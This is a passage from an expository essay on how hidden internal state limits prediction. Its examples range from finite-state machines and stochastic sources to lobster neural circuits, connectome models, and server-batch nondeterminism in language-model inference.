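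In one example, a single input at time 2 would identify the state of a three-state machine. If the tester sends another input at time 4, before the first answer has arrived, two of the starting states produce the same pair of outputs at times 5 and 6 but end in different states. The outputs aren't labelled with the inputs they belong to, and they may come back in the wrong order. Here the tester can avoid the problem by waiting for the first answer.

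The theorem assumes a finite number of states, deterministic transitions, and a tester with enough time. The rest of this discussion drops each assumption.

### Stored secrets

An electronic lock whose owner can set any four-digit code has 10,000 possible states. Someone could know every detail of its simple architecture without knowing the code. Each wrong code leaves the lock closed and eliminates one possibility. Finding the code takes about 5,000 tries on average and at most 9,999, since only one code remains after 9,999 failures.

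This depends on how much each output reveals, not only on the number of states. If a lock with the same 10,000 codes reported whether each attempt was too high or too low, a tester could identify the code in at most 13 tries by splitting the remaining range each time. If it clicked whenever a digit was right, the tester could find each digit separately, in at most 36 tries altogether. The ordinary lock is designed to reveal as little as possible, and many also block further attempts after a few failures. With a limit of three tries, a stranger has 3 chances in 10,000 of opening it.

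A stored secret code stays the same until its owner changes it, so anyone who knows it can forecast the response to every attempt until then.

### Renewed chance

The Simple Nonunifilar Source is a machine with two states, A and B, that takes no inputs and emits a 0 or a 1 at each step. In state A it always emits 1, then stays in A or moves to B with equal probability. In state B it either emits 1 and stays or emits 0 and returns to A, also with equal probability. *Equivalence of History and Generator Epsilon-Machines* (2011) uses this machine as one of its examples.

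An observer who knows the design and sees a 0 knows that the machine is now in A, because the machine always returns to A when it outputs a 0. The next output must be 1, but after that step the observer no longer knows the state, because the machine could have either stayed in A or moved to B.

What should the observer forecast after a 0 followed by several 1s? Let b be the probability that the machine is in B. The next output can be 1 in three ways:

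- The machine is in A and stays there, with probability (1 − b)/2.
- It is in A and moves to B, with probability (1 − b)/2.
- It is in B and stays there, with probability b/2.

Together these give a probability of 1 − b/2. The two cases that end in B have a combined probability of (1 − b)/2 + b/2 = 1/2. So if the output is indeed 1, the new probability that the machine is in B is

b′ = (1/2) / (1 − b/2) = 1/(2 − b).

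Right after a 0, b is 0. One 1 raises it to 1/2, a second to 2/3 and a third to 3/4. After n ones it is n/(n + 1), and putting that value into the formula gives (n + 1)/(n + 2), so the pattern continues. Since only state B can emit a 0, and does so half the time, the best forecast of a 0 is

n / (2(n + 1)).

| Ones since the last 0 | Probability of state B | Best forecast of a 0 | True chance in A | True chance in B |
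|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 3/8 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 9 | 9/10 | 9/20 | 0 | 1/2 |

After a single 1, the observer gives a 25 percent chance that the next symbol is 0, although the actual chance is either zero or 50 percent. The forecast is still correct in the sense that a 0 follows in a quarter of such cases. As the run of ones gets longer, state B becomes more likely but never certain. Long runs are also uncommon. The probability that a run lasts at least n ones is (n + 1)/2ⁿ, which is about 2 percent for n = 9.

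Randomness alone doesn't prevent an observer from knowing a machine's internal state. Suppose a different machine has two states, A and B. In A, it either emits 0 and stays there or emits 1 and moves to B, with equal probability. In B, it always emits 1 and returns to A. Once an observer has seen a 0, they can always work out the current state by counting the ones since then. The machine is in B after an odd number and in A after an even number. The observer can't predict the next output from A better than chance, but that output reveals which state the machine is in next.

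*Exact Synchronization for Finite-State Sources* (2010) considers an observer who has the correct model of such a machine but sees only its outputs. The observer's uncertainty about the state shrinks towards zero whenever the machine is finite, has no redundant states, and has a next state determined by its present state and output. The first two-state machine doesn't meet the last condition, because it can move to either state after outputting a 1 from state A.

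The best forecaster of that machine is also more complicated than the machine. The observer's belief can be 0, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on indefinitely, and each value calls for a different forecast. *Bayesian Structural Inference for Hidden Processes* (2013) notes that any equivalent machine whose next state is determined by its present state and output would need infinitely many states. *Measurement-Induced Randomness and Structure in Controlled Qubit Processes* (2019) describes such beliefs as an observer's states of knowledge about the machine. Someone who built a model from the outputs alone, and wanted to be able to track its state, would therefore need infinitely many states to model a two-state device. In practice, cutting the series off at nine would lose very little accuracy.

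### Growing errors

A deterministic system can also become unpredictable if small differences in its state grow. Suppose a device stores a number x between 0 and 1. At each step it shows 1 if x is at least one half and 0 otherwise, then doubles x and drops any whole part. If x starts at 0.8125, it moves to 0.625, then 0.25, then 0.5, and the device shows 1, 1, 0, 1.

In binary, 0.8125 is 0.1101, and the device reads out the digits one at a time, discarding each one. Someone who has measured the first ten binary digits of x can forecast the next ten outputs perfectly but has no information about the eleventh. An initial error of about 1/1,024 doubles at every step, so after ten steps it is as large as the whole range. Forecasting twenty steps requires a measurement 1,024 times as accurate.

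If errors grow by a factor r at each step, an initial error ε reaches a size T after about

log(T/ε) / log r

steps. With r = 2 and an error that can grow 1,024-fold before it matters, this gives ten steps. With r = 1.1, the same measurement lasts about 73 steps. If r is less than 1, errors shrink, and nobody needs to measure the state for long-range forecasts. For instance, if a device halves its stored number at each step and adds half of the latest input, two copies that started as far apart as possible will differ by less than a thousandth after ten identical inputs.

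Watching the doubling device for longer doesn't help either. A hundred outputs reveal the first hundred binary digits of its starting value, but the device has already discarded those digits, so the observer learns nothing about what comes next. The opposite happened in Moore's machine, where one input fixed the present state and could make the starting state impossible to recover.

The homing theorem doesn't apply because x can take infinitely many values. A computer that stored x to only fifty binary digits would be a finite machine, and after fifty steps it would show only 0s. The observer would then know its state exactly, but by then the computer would no longer imitate the original device well.

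### What knowing the state is worth

We can measure the value of knowing the state by how much it reduces uncertainty about the next output. If the chance of a 0 is p, the uncertainty in bits is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

The uncertainty of a forecast can be measured by its entropy, which is 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 when the result is certain. The value of knowing the internal state is the uncertainty of the best forecast made without that knowledge, minus the average uncertainty of the best forecast made with it.

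Take the two-state random machine after a 0 and a single 1. Without the state, the best forecast of a 0 is 1/4, and H(1/4) is about 0.811 bit. With the state, there are two equally likely cases. In A the next output is certain, so the uncertainty is 0, and in B it is a coin toss, so the uncertainty is 1 bit. The average is 0.5 bit, and the value of knowing the state is

0.811 − 0.5 = 0.311 bit.

This is also the average log-score advantage of a forecaster who sees the state over the best forecaster who does not. The value falls to about 0.252 bit after two 1s and 0.093 after nine, because the observer is already fairly sure that the machine is in B. It is zero immediately after a 0, because the observer then knows the state.

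Over a long run, we can compare people who know different things about this machine.

| What the forecaster knows | Average uncertainty per output |
|---|---|
| A quarter of all outputs are 0 | 0.811 bit |
| The last output, and how often a 0 follows each kind | 0.689 bit |
| The architecture and every past output | 0.678 bit |
| The architecture and the present state | 0.500 bit |

Forecasting from the architecture and the entire history improves very little on forecasting from the last output alone. Seeing the state improves the forecast by a further 0.178 bit per output on average. Even then, half a bit of uncertainty remains that a better instrument couldn't remove, because the machine is in B half the time and its output there is as random as a fair coin toss.

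A single reading of the state also has limited use, because the machine is equally likely to be in A or B after the next step, whichever state it is in now. The reading therefore doesn't improve an advance forecast of the output after next, which is 0 with probability 1/4 either way. It can help a little more if the observer also sees the next output. If the reading was B and that output is 1, the machine must still be in B.

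An observer's uncertainty about a system's internal state is sometimes temporary. *Regularities Unseen, Randomness Observed* adds up the observer's average uncertainty about the state at every step until it disappears, and calls the total synchronization information. For example, a device that repeats 1, 1, 0 forever has three possible phases, so a new observer starts with log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits, of uncertainty. One output in three is a 0, which reveals the phase, while a 1 leaves two possibilities. The average uncertainty is therefore 2/3 of a bit after one output and zero after two, for a total of about 2.25 bits. For the two-state random machine, the total would grow without limit.

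*Synchronization and Control in Intrinsic and Designed Computation* (Crutchfield, Ellison and colleagues, 2010) uses the term oracular information for what hidden states reveal about the future beyond what past outputs reveal. This quantity covers the whole future, not just the next output as the figures above do.

The value in bits of knowing a system's internal state also depends on which forecasts people need. If someone enters a random code into a four-digit lock, a stranger can forecast that the lock will stay closed and be right 9,999 times in 10,000. Knowing the lock's code reduces the uncertainty of that forecast by only about 0.0015 bit. The code matters to a thief because the thief chooses which code to enter.

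### Forecasts that survive

Long-run frequencies often don't depend on the hidden state. The two-state machine spends half its time in each state, so a quarter of its outputs are 0, with an average of three 1s between consecutive 0s. The frequencies for Moore's machine depend on its inputs, but if someone chooses each input by tossing a coin, 4 outputs in 13 will be 1 in the long run, whichever state the machine starts in. The doubling device produces 0s and 1s equally often in the long run for almost every starting value. For exceptions such as 1/7, where it repeats 0, 0, 1 forever, the frequencies differ, so even a forecast of frequencies can depend on an assumption about the state.

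Architectures also rule out some sequences. The two-state machine never emits two 0s in a row. In Moore's machine, a 1 is always followed by at least two 0s, because state 4 leads to state 2 and state 2 leads only to states 1 and 3. These predictions don't require knowing the state, and a single reliable counterexample would refute the architecture. They can also be quite informative. A biased coin that gives 0 a quarter of the time matches the two-state machine's frequency of 0s, but it has only about a 1 in 200 chance of producing a hundred outputs without two 0s in a row.

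A slightly better rival always emits 1 after a 0, and emits 0 with probability 1/3 after a 1. It has the right frequency of 0s and never emits two 0s in a row. Distinguishing it from the two-state machine requires forecasts based on recent outputs. After exactly one 1 since the last 0, the probability that the next output is 0 is 1/3 for the rival and 1/4 for the two-state machine. After nine 1s, it is still 1/3 for the rival but 9/20 for the two-state machine. An observer can check these probabilities without seeing the state by recording what follows many runs of each length.

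Other conditional forecasts apply if someone manages to read or set the state. The architecture predicts that a machine in A will never emit a 0 next and that a machine in B will do so half the time. It also predicts that a machine in B stays there after emitting a 1. A table of forecasts for each run length could predict the outputs equally well from the outside, but it doesn't include A or B, so it gives no prediction for what happens when an experimenter sets the machine to one of them.

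## Telling a wrong architecture from missing information

Suppose a tester predicts that an adder will output 75 for 52 + 23, but it outputs 76. The tester may be wrong about how the device adds. Or the device may add exactly as the tester thinks, but have a 1 left over in its carry store, which is part of its state, or a digit adder that gives 6 for 2 + 3. The digit adder's error is a wrong parameter, a value that stays fixed while the device is in use.

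A few more sums can distinguish these causes. If a leftover carry caused the error, repeating 52 + 23 gives 75, because the first attempt used up the carry and produced no new one. If the digit adder computes 2 + 3 as 6, repeating 52 + 23 gives 76 again, and 12 + 13 gives 26. If 52 + 23 always gives 76 but 12 + 13 gives 25, neither explanation fits, and the tester should consider another architecture, such as a table of sums with one bad entry.

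| Cause of the failed forecast | How often each outcome occurs | What happens when the tester supplies the missing value |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody saw the state | As forecast, although single forecasts miss | Forecasts improve, but the tester may need a new reading each time |
| A parameter is unknown | Consistently different from the forecast | One measurement improves every later forecast that depends on it |
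| The architecture is wrong | Usually different from the forecast | No allowed value removes the error, or the value that removes it causes another |

For systems less orderly than an adder, the diagnosis takes three steps:

1. Collect many occasions on which the architecture gives the same forecast, and compare the frequencies of the outcomes with it.
2. Measure or set the missing values, then check on new occasions whether the error shrinks by as much as the architecture predicts.
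3. Give the same values to a deliberately wrong architecture. If its forecasts improve just as much, the improvement is no evidence for the original one.

Frequencies help only if the state varies between occasions. A thousand attempts to open one lock with the same code all depend on the same secret combination, so the tester would need to try many locks.

### Working through the two-state machine

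After a 0 and three 1s, the two-state random machine emits a 0 with probability 3/8, as the earlier derivation showed. Over 800 such occasions, which take about 6,400 outputs to collect, it should emit about 300 zeros. The standard deviation is

√(800 × 3/8 × 5/8) ≈ 13.7.

An observer who predicts a 1 and sees a 0 learns almost nothing, since that happens three times in eight. But 400 zeros would be more than seven standard deviations above the forecast, which bad luck with the unseen state could not plausibly explain.

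A defender can still blame the machine's two parameters, which are the probability of moving from state A to state B and the probability of emitting a 0 in B. The design sets both to one half. If both were 0.608, about 400 zeros would be normal. But that would also change other forecasts, such as the chance of a 0 after a single 1. This chance is the product of the two probabilities, so it would rise from 25 to 37 percent.

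| Architecture | Zeros in 800 occasions after one 1 | Zeros in 800 occasions after three 1s |
|---|---|---|
| Two states, both probabilities 0.5 | 200 | 300 |
| Two states, both probabilities 0.608 | 296 | 400 |
| Wrong on purpose: a 0 has probability 1/3 after any 1 | 267 | 267 |

Suppose the observer counts 200 zeros after one 1 and 400 after three. The product of the two probabilities must then be about one quarter, which limits the chance of a 0 after three 1s to at most 3/8. The observer can therefore reject the two-state design, whatever its settings.

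If the counts are 200 and 300, the observer next reads the machine's state. Of the 800 occasions after three 1s, the machine should be in A about 200 times, with no zeros, and in B about 600 times, with zeros on half of them. Knowing the state should reduce the average uncertainty about the next output from 0.954 to 0.75 bit. As a control, the observer can shuffle the readings so that each is paired with an output from a different occasion. Zeros should then be equally common after both readings.

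The deliberately wrong architecture in the table shows how strong the test is. After three 1s, the count of 300 is only 2.5 standard deviations above that architecture's forecast of 267, so those 800 occasions alone don't separate the two designs firmly. The count after a single 1 separates them better, because it is five standard deviations below the forecast.

Few systems are simple enough to check every parameter value by algebra. Talpir and Schneidman (2026), in *Identifying structural design principles shaping the computational abilities of recurrent neural networks*, instead searched for working weights by training. They trained each of the 4,096 possible wirings of four neurons on all 65,536 yes-or-no functions of four binary inputs, ten times per function from different random weights. They counted a wiring as able to compute a function if at least one run got every input right. Most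 wirings could compute only a small number of functions.

Ten failed runs suggest that the wiring is at fault, but they don't prove it. The chance of ten failures in a row is about 0.1 percent if training finds a solution half the time, but about 11 percent if it finds one only a fifth of the time. A network with no connections between its neurons can be ruled out without training, because the neurons' values stop depending on the input after a single step, so the network can only give the same answer to every input.

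### The lobster's stomach

The stomatogastric ganglion, a small cluster of neurons, drives muscles in the stomachs of crabs and lobsters. Part of it produces the pyloric rhythm, in which a pacemaker group, a neuron called LP and a group called PY fire bursts in that order. Researchers know how these cells connect, so the circuit is a good test of how much an architecture predicts when its parameters are unknown.

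Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) simulated 20,250,000 versions of a simplified circuit with three model neurons and seven synapses. They tried 150 combinations of neurons with different properties and gave each synapse five or six possible strengths, ranging from zero to strong enough to almost determine the receiving neuron's voltage. They compared the simulated rhythms with recordings from 99 lobsters on 15 measures, such as the length of a cycle. In 452,516 circuits (2.2 percent), every measure fell within two standard deviations of the lobsters' average.

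All 150 combinations of neurons appeared among these circuits, and six of the seven synapses took every strength tested. Two standard deviations allow quite different rhythms, but Prinz and colleagues also picked out 534 circuits that differed from one fast example by less than 10 percent on every measure. Even among these, most synapse strengths covered the whole range. That range includes zero, so some successful circuits lack a connection that others have. In this case, there is therefore no sharp distinction between an unknown parameter and a different architecture.

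The synapse from LP to PY could vary much less. Its conductance was above 3 nanosiemens in only 0.1 percent of the successful circuits and never above 30, although the simulations included values up to 100. A forecaster who knows none of the other strengths can therefore use the model to predict that this synapse is weak, as it is in real animals.

The simulations show which circuits could produce the rhythm, but they don't establish which ones lobsters have. In *Models wagging the dog*, Nowotny, Szucs and colleagues used their own experiments and models to critically examine the conclusion that real circuits vary this much. Real animals do vary, and *Thermal acclimation and habitat-dependent differences in temperature robustness* cites two- to sixfold differences in the expression of ion channel genes within a single type of neuron. Those differences are in channels rather than synapses,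 though, and are far smaller than the hundredfold range that Prinz and colleagues simulated.

### The same circuits under stress

Circuits that behave alike under normal conditions can behave very differently under extreme ones. In *Temperature compensation in a small rhythmic circuit*, Alonso and Marder (2020) built 36 models that maintained the pyloric rhythm as it sped up between 10 and 25°C. At higher temperatures, some models fell silent and others fired irregularly.

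They also removed currents, the flows of charge through particular types of ion channel. In one model, removing the A-type potassium current disrupted the rhythm at 10°C but left it nearly normal at 25°C. In another, removing the calcium-dependent potassium current only slowed the rhythm at 10°C but silenced the circuit at 25°C. For most currents, about half the models responded differently at the two temperatures. So if a researcher removes a current at 10°C and wrongly predicts the same effect at 25°C, the wiring diagram may still be right. The error is evidence against the assumption that the current does the same job at both temperatures.

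In a third model, a pacemaker stopped firing as the temperature rose and, during cooling, restarted only about 2°C below the point where it had stopped. At a given temperature between these two points, its connections and parameter values are the same in both directions, but whether it fires depends on whether it has been warming or cooling. The missing information is therefore the pacemaker's state, so knowing its recent history would help predict whether it fires, but measuring its conductances more precisely would not.

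Experiments on living circuits show a similar spread. *Thermal acclimation and habitat-dependent differences in temperature robustness* reports that both the temperature at which the rhythm crashes and the form of the crash vary between individual crabs of the same species. In most crashes from cold, the rhythm slows, one type of neuron (usually LP) drops out, and then the pacemaker fails. Crashes from heat varied too much to summarize this way. The architecture and recordings from many crabs therefore let us predict the form of a cold crash fairly specifically, but that of a heat crash much less so.

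Changes in pH also expose differences. In *Two central pattern generators from the crab, Cancer borealis, respond robustly*, Haley, Hampton and Marder (2018) found that rhythms generally survived from pH 6.1 to 8.8, but that sensitivity varied greatly between animals. In *Alterations in network robustness upon simultaneous temperature and pH perturbations*, Hampton, Kedia and Marder (2024) raised the temperature at different pH levels. The rhythms differed little between pH levels until they were close to crashing, but they crashed at lower temperatures when the pH was extreme. Observing only the normal rhythm would have revealed little of this.

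Other inputs can hide the differences again. *Convergent Comodulation Reduces Interindividual Variability of Circuit Output* reports that burst timing varied more between individuals after researchers cut the circuit off from the signals that normally modulate it. Adding neuropeptides, which are among those signals, usually reduced the variation.

There are two ways to forecast or control such a circuit without knowing its parameters. The first is to find all the values that fit the data and keep only the predictions they share. *Training deep neural density estimators to identify mechanistic models of neural dynamics* describes a method for estimating that set and applies it to 31 parameters of the pyloric model. The second is to measure how the circuit is responding and adjust it accordingly. Fyon, Franci and colleagues (2026), in *Neuromodulation supports robust rhythmic pattern transitions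 in degenerate central pattern generators*, simulated 200 networks that control a four-legged gait, with conductances that varied up to fivefold. A fixed adjustment works unreliably in such networks because neurons that behave alike can respond differently to it. A controller that accounted for each neuron's current condition reliably switched the networks from gallop to trot.

The controller produced no stable gait in networks with one controlling neuron per gait, but it did in networks with two. Fyon and colleagues also offer a proof that one neuron can never be enough for a gallop. However, one step seems to hold only if a single number describes each neuron's state, and describing their simulated neurons takes several. The evidence against the one-neuron wiring therefore comes mainly from the simulations.

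### What a wiring diagram leaves open

A connectome is a map of the connections between neurons. Even a complete one usually leaves out how strongly and how quickly each neuron responds to its input. In *Fundamental Activity Constraints Lead to Specific Interpretations of the Connectome* (2017), Schuecker, Schmidt and colleagues say that realistic network models remain underconstrained even when they include the best available data on connections.

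The fruit fly's visual system is the most encouraging case. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) built a network with the fly's measured wiring and trained its unknown parameters on a visual motion task. *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap*, which reviews work of this kind, says such networks accurately predicted neural responses across dozens of experimental conditions. Lappalainen and colleagues found that this approach is more likely to work when each neuron connects to relatively few others, as neurons in real brains do.

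In *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* (*Nature Neuroscience*, 2025), Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar simulated a "teacher" network and trained a "student" to do the same task. They gave the student the teacher's connections but not the properties of its neurons. The student could learn the task and still have quite different activity inside. When they also trained it to match recordings from a small subset of the teacher's neurons, its other neurons came to behave like the teacher's too. *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap* summarises the theory as saying that a fixed wiring diagram allows many patterns of activity, and that a few recordings can distinguish between them. Likewise, in the model that multiplies by a and then by b, a single recording between the two steps is enough to determine both numbers.

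Recordings also give researchers a way to test the wiring. They can fit the unknown properties to recordings from some neurons, then forecast the activity of neurons they held back. The right wiring diagram should improve those forecasts. A model with the wrong diagram may still have enough parameters to match the neurons it was fitted to, but predict the others badly. Researchers can also test the model on new stimuli. Ito, Haufler and colleagues (2026) report in *Deep-learning-assisted simulation of a cortical circuit* that a model of about 67,000 neurons in the mouse visual cortex, trained only on responses to drifting stripes, generalised to natural scenes.

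### Does the fly's wiring learn faster?

When a model built from a connectome performs well, it still needs to be compared with a control model that has the wrong connectome. Dhiman (2026) ran a series of such controls in *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks*, using a fly vision network with 45,669 model neurons and 1,513,231 connections, to test whether a network with the real wiring learns to identify the direction of a moving edge faster than one with random wiring.

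At first, the fly's wiring seemed to help. After five training steps, the network with that wiring had an error of 0.514, against 0.698 for a randomly wired network, and much lower activity. But both networks had started from weights already trained on the fly's wiring. Dhiman then started both from the same random weights, and later replaced the random wiring with a stricter control, in which connections swap targets but every neuron keeps its number of inputs and outputs.

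| Comparison after five steps | Control's error minus the fly's | Control's activity minus the fly's |
|---|---|---|
| Weights from the fly's wiring, random control | 0.1841 | 1.2056 |
| Random weights, random control | −0.0020 | 0.0323 |
| Random weights, control with swapped connections | 0.0003 | −0.0106 |

Dhiman credits the fairer start with removing the difference in error and the stricter control with removing the difference in activity. But the fairer start seems to have removed nearly all of both differences, since it cut the difference in activity by 97 percent before the stricter control was added.

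The stricter control was also fairly weak, because Dhiman's 250,000 swaps changed two connections each and left at least two-thirds of the fly's connections in place. After five training steps, the networks had barely begun to learn. Their error was about 0.52, and a network that always answers zero would have an error of 0.5 if the error is averaged over the two coordinates of the direction, as it usually is. The experiment shows convincingly that the original advantage came from the starting weights. It doesn't show whether the fly's wiring helps a network that has finished training, and it doesn't test Lappalainen and colleagues' predictions of neural activity.

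Whether a control is fair also depends on the claim. *A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome* (2026) concludes that in the fly larva, the number and strength of connections govern the overall response, while the exact wiring governs how inputs travel through the network. Comparing only average activity would miss the effect of the exact wiring.

### Neurons that nobody recorded

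Researchers often have no wiring diagram and infer connections from activity. They usually record only a small fraction of the neurons, and the unrecorded ones can distort the inferred connections. Brinkman, Rieke and colleagues (2017) derived an approximate formula for this distortion in *Predicting how and when hidden neurons skew measured synaptic interactions*. In this formula, the measured influence of one neuron on another equals the true connection plus a contribution from every path between them that runs through unrecorded neurons.

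Take a circuit in which neuron 1 excites neuron 2 with strength 0.5. It also excites an unrecorded neuron 3 with strength 1, and neuron 3 inhibits neuron 2 with strength −0.8. If neuron 3 passes on its input with a gain of 1, the total measured influence of neuron 1 on neuron 2 is

0.5 + (1 × 1 × −0.8) = −0.3.

A researcher who records only neurons 1 and 2 would conclude that neuron 1 inhibits neuron 2, although the direct connection is excitatory. The timing gives a clue, because the direct signal arrives first. In the version Brinkman and colleagues work out in full, neuron 2 becomes briefly more likely to fire and then less likely, which matches experimental measurements.

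The inferred connection of −0.3 summarises the behaviour well and will keep giving good forecasts as long as neuron 3 behaves as usual. Silencing neuron 3 shows that it is wrong as a description of the architecture, because the influence then jumps to +0.5. Recording neuron 3 would also reveal the error, but recording neurons 1 and 2 for longer would not. Different hidden circuits can produce nearly identical measurements.

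The effect of hidden neurons in a large network depends on how strong the connections are. Suppose 10,000 neurons all connect to each other, with excitation and inhibition mixed at random. If each connection has strength 1/√10,000, or 0.01, a path through one hidden neuron contributes 0.0001. About 10,000 such paths with random signs add up to roughly 0.01, as much as the direct connection. If each connection has strength 1/10,000 instead, the sum is only about 1 percent of the direct connection. Brinkman and colleagues reach the same conclusion for sparse random networks, and say that recent experiments found the stronger, square-root scaling.

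### One prompt, eighty answers

Language models have a setting called temperature, which controls how randomly they choose each token. At zero, the model should always choose the most probable token, so the same request should get the same answer every time, but in practice the answers often differ.

In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, sent the same request 1,000 times at temperature zero to Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba. They asked it to tell them about the physicist Richard Feynman, with answers of 1,000 tokens, and got 80 different answers. The most common one appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 said that Feynman was born in Queens, New York, and the other eight said New York City.

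As He and colleagues found, the calculations a model uses to produce text normally give identical results when the server does exactly the same work twice. This counts against a popular explanation for why answers vary, which is that a graphics processor runs many calculations at once and adds up the results in whatever order they finish. The order matters because computers round. A calculator that keeps three significant digits rounds 100 + 0.4 to 100, so adding 0.4 twice leaves it at 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. If this explanation were right, answers would vary even when the server repeated exactly the same work.

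The rest of the server's work changed. A server processes requests from many users together in batches, and the batch size affects how the software splits up its additions. The model's computed values therefore depend very slightly on how busy the server is. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one is chosen, and every later token depends on that choice.

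He and colleagues rewrote three of the model's basic operations so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers were then identical. The fix made processing slower. In a test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26.

The batch is an unseen state that belongs to the server rather than the model. Someone who knew the architecture and every weight but couldn't see the server could have predicted the first 102 tokens perfectly and the birthplace 99 percent of the time. Their best guess at the whole answer would have been right less than 8 percent of the time. Once the batch no longer affected the output, the variation disappeared, which is the strongest result the second step of the diagnosis can give.

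Outsiders who use a model through a company's servers usually can't control the batch, but they can send the same prompt repeatedly and count how often each answer appears. If the mix of answers drifts back and forth over a day, server load is a plausible cause. If the mix changes suddenly and stays changed, the company has more likely altered the model or its settings, which are parameters. Anyone comparing two prompts should also send each one many times, because with one answer per prompt, a difference between batches can look like an effect of the wording.

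### When hidden state becomes an excuse

In the nineteenth century, astronomers twice attributed a planet's unexpected orbit to missing information, and they were right only the first time. Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted, so Urbain Le Verrier proposed an unseen planet and calculated where it should be. In 1846 Johann Galle found Neptune within about a degree of that position. Mercury's orbit also disagreed slightly with the theory, and in 1859 Le Verrier proposed another unseen planet, closer to the Sun, but nobody could confirm it. In 1915 Einstein explained Mercury's orbit with a new theory of gravity, so the error was in Newton's theory.

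Both proposals were respectable because each gave observers a rough place to look. Appealing to hidden state becomes an excuse when the architecture's defender can choose the state's value after every failed prediction and nothing could show that the choice was wrong. A machine with enough hidden states can reproduce any finite record, so a defender with that freedom never has to give up any architecture.

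A defender can prevent this by writing down in advance:

- how many values the state can take, and which outcomes each value rules out;
- what changes the state, and how long a value lasts;
- which reading or reset would reveal it, and how much forecasts should then improve;
- how often each outcome should occur when nobody sees the state;
- which result would make the defender abandon the architecture.

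These commitments leave a defender of the two-state machine few ways to explain away a failed prediction. A defender could explain the 800 outputs after three 1s by saying that the machine was in B whenever it emitted a 0 and in A whenever it emitted a 1. That fits every output, but under the architecture B emits a 1 half the time, and on this account it emitted 300 zeros and no 1s. The chance of that is 1 in 2³⁰⁰, or about 1 in 10⁹⁰. Choosing the state after seeing each output also requires too much extra information, up to 1 bit per output, when actually knowing the state improves these forecasts by only about 0.2 bit.

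Crab researchers can legitimately say that unknown conductances explain why one animal's rhythm crashed at a lower temperature than another's. They can test this by measuring the conductances of the next animals before heating them and predicting whose rhythm will crash first. Some findings would count against their model whatever the unmeasured values were, such as many animals with both a strong synapse from LP to PY and a normal rhythm.

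A company that blames server load for one bad answer can commit to a similar test by sending the same request repeatedly at temperature zero, with software that removes the effect of the batch. If the answers still vary, something other than the batch is causing the variation. If they are all the same and all bad, the problem is in the model.
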